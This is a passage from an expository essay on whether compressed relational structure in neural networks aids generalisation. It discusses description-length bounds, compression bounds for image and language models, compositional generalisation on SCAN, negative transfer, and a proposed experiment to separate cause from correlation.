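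The best-supported similarity between brains and networks is therefore in representational format, on tasks with a handful of conditions. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* introduces the subject with a restaurant visit, which is far richer than any of these tasks. Even a simplified visit with four roles and ten people to fill them allows 5,040 assignments if nobody plays two roles, while the monkeys' task had eight conditions. Researchers need many trials of each condition to measure its geometry, so they could record only a tiny share of these assignments.

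## Whether compressed relational structure improves generalisation

A regular code for familiar conditions, like the one in the monkeys' neurons, does not necessarily help with unfamiliar ones. Whether it helps depends largely on what is new about them. For a network trained on restaurant stories, the new input might be a new sample of stories from the same source. It might be a new combination of known parts, such as a story in which Maria, who was always the customer, is the waiter. Or it might come from a new domain with the same relations, such as a visit to a hairdresser, where people also ask for a service, receive it and pay.

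Each kind of generalisation needs its own argument. A mathematical guarantee of generalisation to new samples applies to any model with a short description, relational or not. To generalise to new combinations, a network must represent the parts separately and combine them correctly. Relations learned in one domain help in a new domain only if they hold there too.

The evidence also varies in strength. A correlation shows that structure and generalisation occur together, and a successful prediction from theory gives a reason why they should. Only an intervention, in which researchers change the structure and measure generalisation, can show that the structure causes the generalisation.

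### Why a short description limits error on new samples

For a single model chosen before anyone has seen the data, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the training error can be. With n independent examples, the probability that the model's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most

e^(−2nε²)

But training chooses a model after seeing the data, from an enormous number of candidates, and a bad candidate might fit the examples by luck. To allow for this, one fixes a code in advance that gives every possible model its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. If K is the length of a model's string, the sum of 2^(−K) over all models is then at most 1, a fact known as the Kraft inequality. One can therefore divide a total failure probability δ among the models and give each a share of δ · 2^(−K). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal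 to this share and solving for ε gives

test error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here the test error is the expected error on new examples from the same source. The inequality holds for all models at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

With K = 10,000, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.059. A model that gets 3 percent of its training examples wrong would then have a true error of at most 8.9 percent. The bound becomes uninformative when the model needs about 2.9 bits per training example, because the added term reaches 1. For models with no training errors, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a version without the square root, (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is about 0.7 percent for the same numbers.

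The coding scheme has to be chosen before seeing the data. Otherwise a researcher could train a network of any size and assign it the single-digit code 1. The model also has to fit the training data, since a model that always answers "yes" has a very short code but usually a high training error.

### Bounds for real networks

The weights of most networks take up far more bits than the formula allows, so a useful bound requires heavy compression. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, trained image classifiers whose weights had the form

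θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random table and w is a short list of adjustable numbers. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild θ₀ and P, so only w needs encoding. They also rounded w to a few levels. A network for handwritten digits took up just 0.38 kilobytes, and a tighter relative of the formula above guaranteed an error of at most 11.6 percent. The guarantee was 58.2 percent for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and a weak 93.5 percent for ImageNet, which has a thousand.

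When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels in their data, convolutional networks, which look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, became much harder to compress and lost their advantage over multilayer perceptrons. When they shuffled the labels, no network had an error guarantee below 100 percent. Regular data therefore lead to networks with short descriptions. But shuffling removes the regularity that makes generalisation possible, so the experiment cannot show how much the short description contributes to generalisation.

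Useful generalisation bounds were harder to prove for language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) counted each document as one example, because the words within a document depend on one another. They guaranteed that at most 96.41 percent of a compressed GPT-2 Small's top next-token predictions would be wrong, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing. However, the compressed models often produced ungrammatical text, and there was no useful guarantee for the ordinary GPT-2.

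In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derived a bound that counts tokens instead. With 1.2 trillion tokens, n is so large that ordinary rounding of the weights compresses them enough. At two bits per weight, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 47.50 percent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and 58.26 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. By the simple formula, two bits per weight add roughly 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger, so the larger model gets the weaker guarantee even though it fits the text better.

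This guarantee covers other possible next words after contexts already in the dataset, such as what else might follow "The waiter brought the", but it doesn't cover new contexts. In a separate experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences and then rounded their weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to recall random sequences much sooner than sequences generated by short formulas. This intervention on the weights suggests that compression removes isolated facts before patterns, though Lotfi and colleagues measured accuracy only on sequences from training.

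*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortened the description further by encoding how a model learned instead of its final weights. A student model generates candidate texts from random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A teacher model, trained on real text, picks one for the student to train on, and the code records only that choice. Recording it takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code came to about one bit per parameter and gave better bounds than four-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no damage. Among models with the same prediction error, larger ones had shorter codes. However, the code describes the student, which is an imperfect copy of a normally trained model.

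A good generalisation bound may not explain why a network generalises. *Position* (2025), an audit of generalisation measures, found that the complexity term in the 2022 bounds hardly changed with the size of the training set. It also objects that a bound can be based on a compressed version of a network that has a large training error, even when the original has almost none. Such a bound may reflect the quality of the compression method more than any property of the original network.

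### Compressing weights and compressing representations

K measures how many bits it takes to describe the network, while the information bottleneck concerns I(X;Z), how much information the network's activations keep about each input. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a network memorises random yes/no labels for a million inputs by mapping every "yes" input to one point and every "no" input to another. Its representation keeps at most 1 bit per input, but storing the answers in its weights takes about a million bits, and it will do no better than chance on new inputs. A network that copies its input unchanged has a very short description, but its representation keeps all the information in the input.

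Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, connect the two quantities with the inequality

I(Xᵐ;Zᵐ) ≤ I(Xᵐ;Zᵐ|φ) + I(Xᵐ;φ)

where Xᵐ is the set of training inputs, Zᵐ is their representations and φ is the learned mapping from one to the other. The first term on the right is the usual bottleneck quantity for a given mapping. The second is how much the mapping itself depends on the training inputs, which cannot exceed the average number of bits needed to encode the weights. The memorising network does well on the first term and badly on the second.

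They also compared measures of compression across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The average information kept per layer correlated at only 0.18 with the gap between training and test error, while their own measure, regret, correlated at 0.92. To calculate regret, they train on a growing share of the data, add up the bits needed to encode each new block's labels with the model trained so far, and subtract the bits needed to encode all the training labels with the final model.

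This result is less decisive than it looks. Each block is new to the model that predicts it, so regret includes a kind of test error, and some correlation with the gap is almost guaranteed. The layers' information also does much better in rank correlations, at 0.74 against 0.88 for regret. A different estimate of the information in the weights had an ordinary correlation of just 0.08, so the method of estimation seems to matter at least as much as the choice between weights and representations. The evidence is also correlational, like the link Conklin and colleagues found between compressed representations and benchmark scores.

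Relational structure can shorten a network's description, because a network with separate codes for payer and payee doesn't need an entry for every possible pair. A shorter description tightens the bound equally whether or not relational structure made it shorter. The bound also applies only to payments from the same source as the training data. If that source never produces a payment from Tom to Maria, a network can satisfy the bound and still get this payment wrong every time.

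### New combinations of known parts

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, tested whether recurrent networks could handle new combinations of familiar words. They used SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network has to translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. The networks were almost perfect when the commands were split randomly into training and test sets. But they did very badly when the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than those in training, or used a word the networks had seen only on its own.

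In the isolated-word test, the network learns that "jump" means JUMP and trains on many longer commands with "walk", "run" and "look". It then has to carry out longer commands with "jump". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes failures on this test to real regularities in the training data, where "jump" never occurs with other words. Its network has an architecture changed to process syntax and meaning separately, and it generalised to new combinations substantially better than other recurrent networks.

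Researchers disagreed about what SCAN measured. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the test does not necessarily require strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) divided the data in new ways, so that networks had to combine familiar words into longer commands such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks generalised considerably more often but still did not learn the underlying rules.

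In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that a standard transformer did much better after meta-learning, or training on many small tasks so that the network learns how to learn a new one. Word meanings changed from task to task, so the network had to infer them from a few examples and then combine them, rather than memorise them. It generalised about as systematically as people did and solved SCAN's isolated-word test, but it still failed on longer sequences. Changing the training tasks was enough to produce this ability, which agrees with Li and Webb's finding that varied data favour rules. The experiment did not separately change how the network represented words and roles.

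### Why separate parts may not be enough

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) examines what happens when a network already has a well-organised representation. It studies kernel models, in which the representation stays fixed and training adjusts only the output weights. The paper calls a representation compositionally structured if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

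For an input with parts z₁ and z₂, they proved that the model's output on the training data has the form

f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term is specific to each pair, so the model can fit any training set. For a new pair, this term is missing, and the model can only add together one value for each part.

Adding is not enough to recognise whether two things belong to the same group. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and the model has learned about them only through other members. It should give a positive output for "A and C" and "D and F", and a negative one for "A and F" and "D and C". The first two outputs add up to

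f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F)

and so do the last two. This sum would have to be both positive and negative, so at least one answer must be wrong, however well the representation separates the items. Ranking is easier, because the model can give each item a score and subtract one score from the other.

Even on tasks that need only addition, the model can fail by relying partly on the term for specific pairs, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. In their example, the model adds two hidden values between −4 and 4, and its training set contains every pair that includes a zero. Its answers to new pairs are too small by a factor

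m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values that occur in training with every other value, and S is the share of the representation devoted to each part. S is 0.5 if the representation encodes only the parts, and lower if it also encodes specific pairs. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m is 0.67, so the model gives about 4.7 for 3 + 4. If −1 and 1 also occur with every other value in training, p is 3 and the answer rises to 6.

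One test of the prediction used convolutional networks that add two handwritten digits. Moving the digits further apart made the networks encode them more separately, and the answers to new pairs came closer to the correct sums. Accuracy on new images of familiar pairs did not change systematically, so the wider spacing had not simply made the task easier. The experiment is nearly a clean intervention on structure, although moving the digits also changes the input. The effect was much smaller in vision transformers.

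The theory's limits do not apply to all networks. A transformer can compare its inputs and change its representation during training, and Li and Webb's networks learned to tell whether tokens were the same or different, even in a reversed-role test. Lippl and Stachenfeld note that other ways of learning could overcome the limits, and they had not tested the theory on large language models.

Newer theory addresses the other SCAN failure, which is on longer sequences. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) derives an amount of training data that guarantees correct answers on longer inputs for certain tasks expressible in C-RASP, a formal language for describing what transformers compute. The proof works by compressing the input strings, and it gives an exponential upper bound on the number of examples needed. This shows that generalisation to longer inputs is possible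 in principle for these tasks, but not that a network with compressed representations would learn it from a realistic amount of data.

### New domains and negative transfer

When two domains share relations, a network that has learned one may have less left to learn in the other. Description length can measure this saving, because a code for the new model that starts from weights trained on the earlier task only has to describe the changes. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the guaranteed upper bound on CIFAR-10 error from 58.2 to 35.1 percent by starting from a network trained on ImageNet. But photographs in the two datasets share textures and shapes as well as any relations, so the improvement may have come from those instead.

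The same reasoning covers negative transfer, in which earlier learning makes a new task harder. Suppose a learner has 10,000 examples and needs 2,000 bits to describe a good model from scratch. At 95 percent confidence, the added term in the bound is 0.26. A suitable earlier model might cut the description to 500 bits, which lowers the term to 0.13. If the earlier model has to be undone first and the description takes 3,000 bits, the term rises to 0.32. Lotfi and colleagues describe negative transfer as a case where the good solutions are hard to compress given what the network has already learned.

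In theory, a misleading schema need not do much harm, because one extra bit could encode the choice to ignore the earlier model and start afresh. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this option and starts from the old weights whether or not they fit. McClelland's network had trouble with the penguin for a similar reason, since it already treated birds as animals that fly. A network with a strong restaurant schema might likewise predict that a seated customer still owes money, even in a canteen where customers pay before they eat.

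Discarded detail causes a different problem, the same one the feather code had when the question was whether an animal can fly. If a network's representation no longer contains the colour of the tablecloth, training only the output layer won't let the network answer questions about that colour. It has to relearn the detail from its input. A wrong expectation about payment is easier to correct, because the representation may still contain the order of events.

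The transfer of low-rank connections in the 2026 preprint by Boboeva's group provides some direct evidence that networks can reuse relations. Training on sequences without the abstract structure did not have the same effect, so the effect is less likely to be a general benefit of earlier training.

### An experiment to isolate the effect

A decisive experiment would vary the structure, hold training performance fixed and measure transfer. The Picbreeder networks and their trained copies differ in how they came about as well as in structure. Researchers could instead train networks with the same design on the same restaurant stories and add a penalty that pushes their representations towards one structure or another.

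One penalty would make the step from payer to payee the same for every name, while another would favour a separate code for each pair of people. A third could remove the colour of the tablecloth by penalising the network whenever a probe can read it. Combining them gives four groups. If separate roles help and discarding the colour has no effect of its own on payments, the results should look like this:

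| Representation | New pairs of people | Loans of books | Questions about decor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate roles, colour kept | Better | Better | Answerable |
| Separate roles, colour discarded | Better | Better | Not answerable |
| One code per pair, colour kept | Worse | Worse | Answerable |
| One code per pair, colour discarded | Worse | Worse | Not answerable |

If compression itself helps, the networks without the colour should also do better on new pairs and loans. The researchers could measure negative transfer by adding stories about refunds, in which the waiter pays the customer, and comparing the networks with one that has had no earlier training.

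All four groups would need the same error on the training stories and on new stories of the same kind. Before testing transfer, the researchers should swap payer and payee inside each network to check that its answers depend on the intended structure. They should then freeze everything except a small output layer, so that the networks cannot rebuild what the penalties removed. Transfer can then be measured by how many examples each network needs to learn the new task. A fifth group, with an equally strong but irrelevant penalty, would show whether penalties improve transfer regardless of what they target. One group may need more training to reach the same error, so the comparison should include networks matched on training steps.
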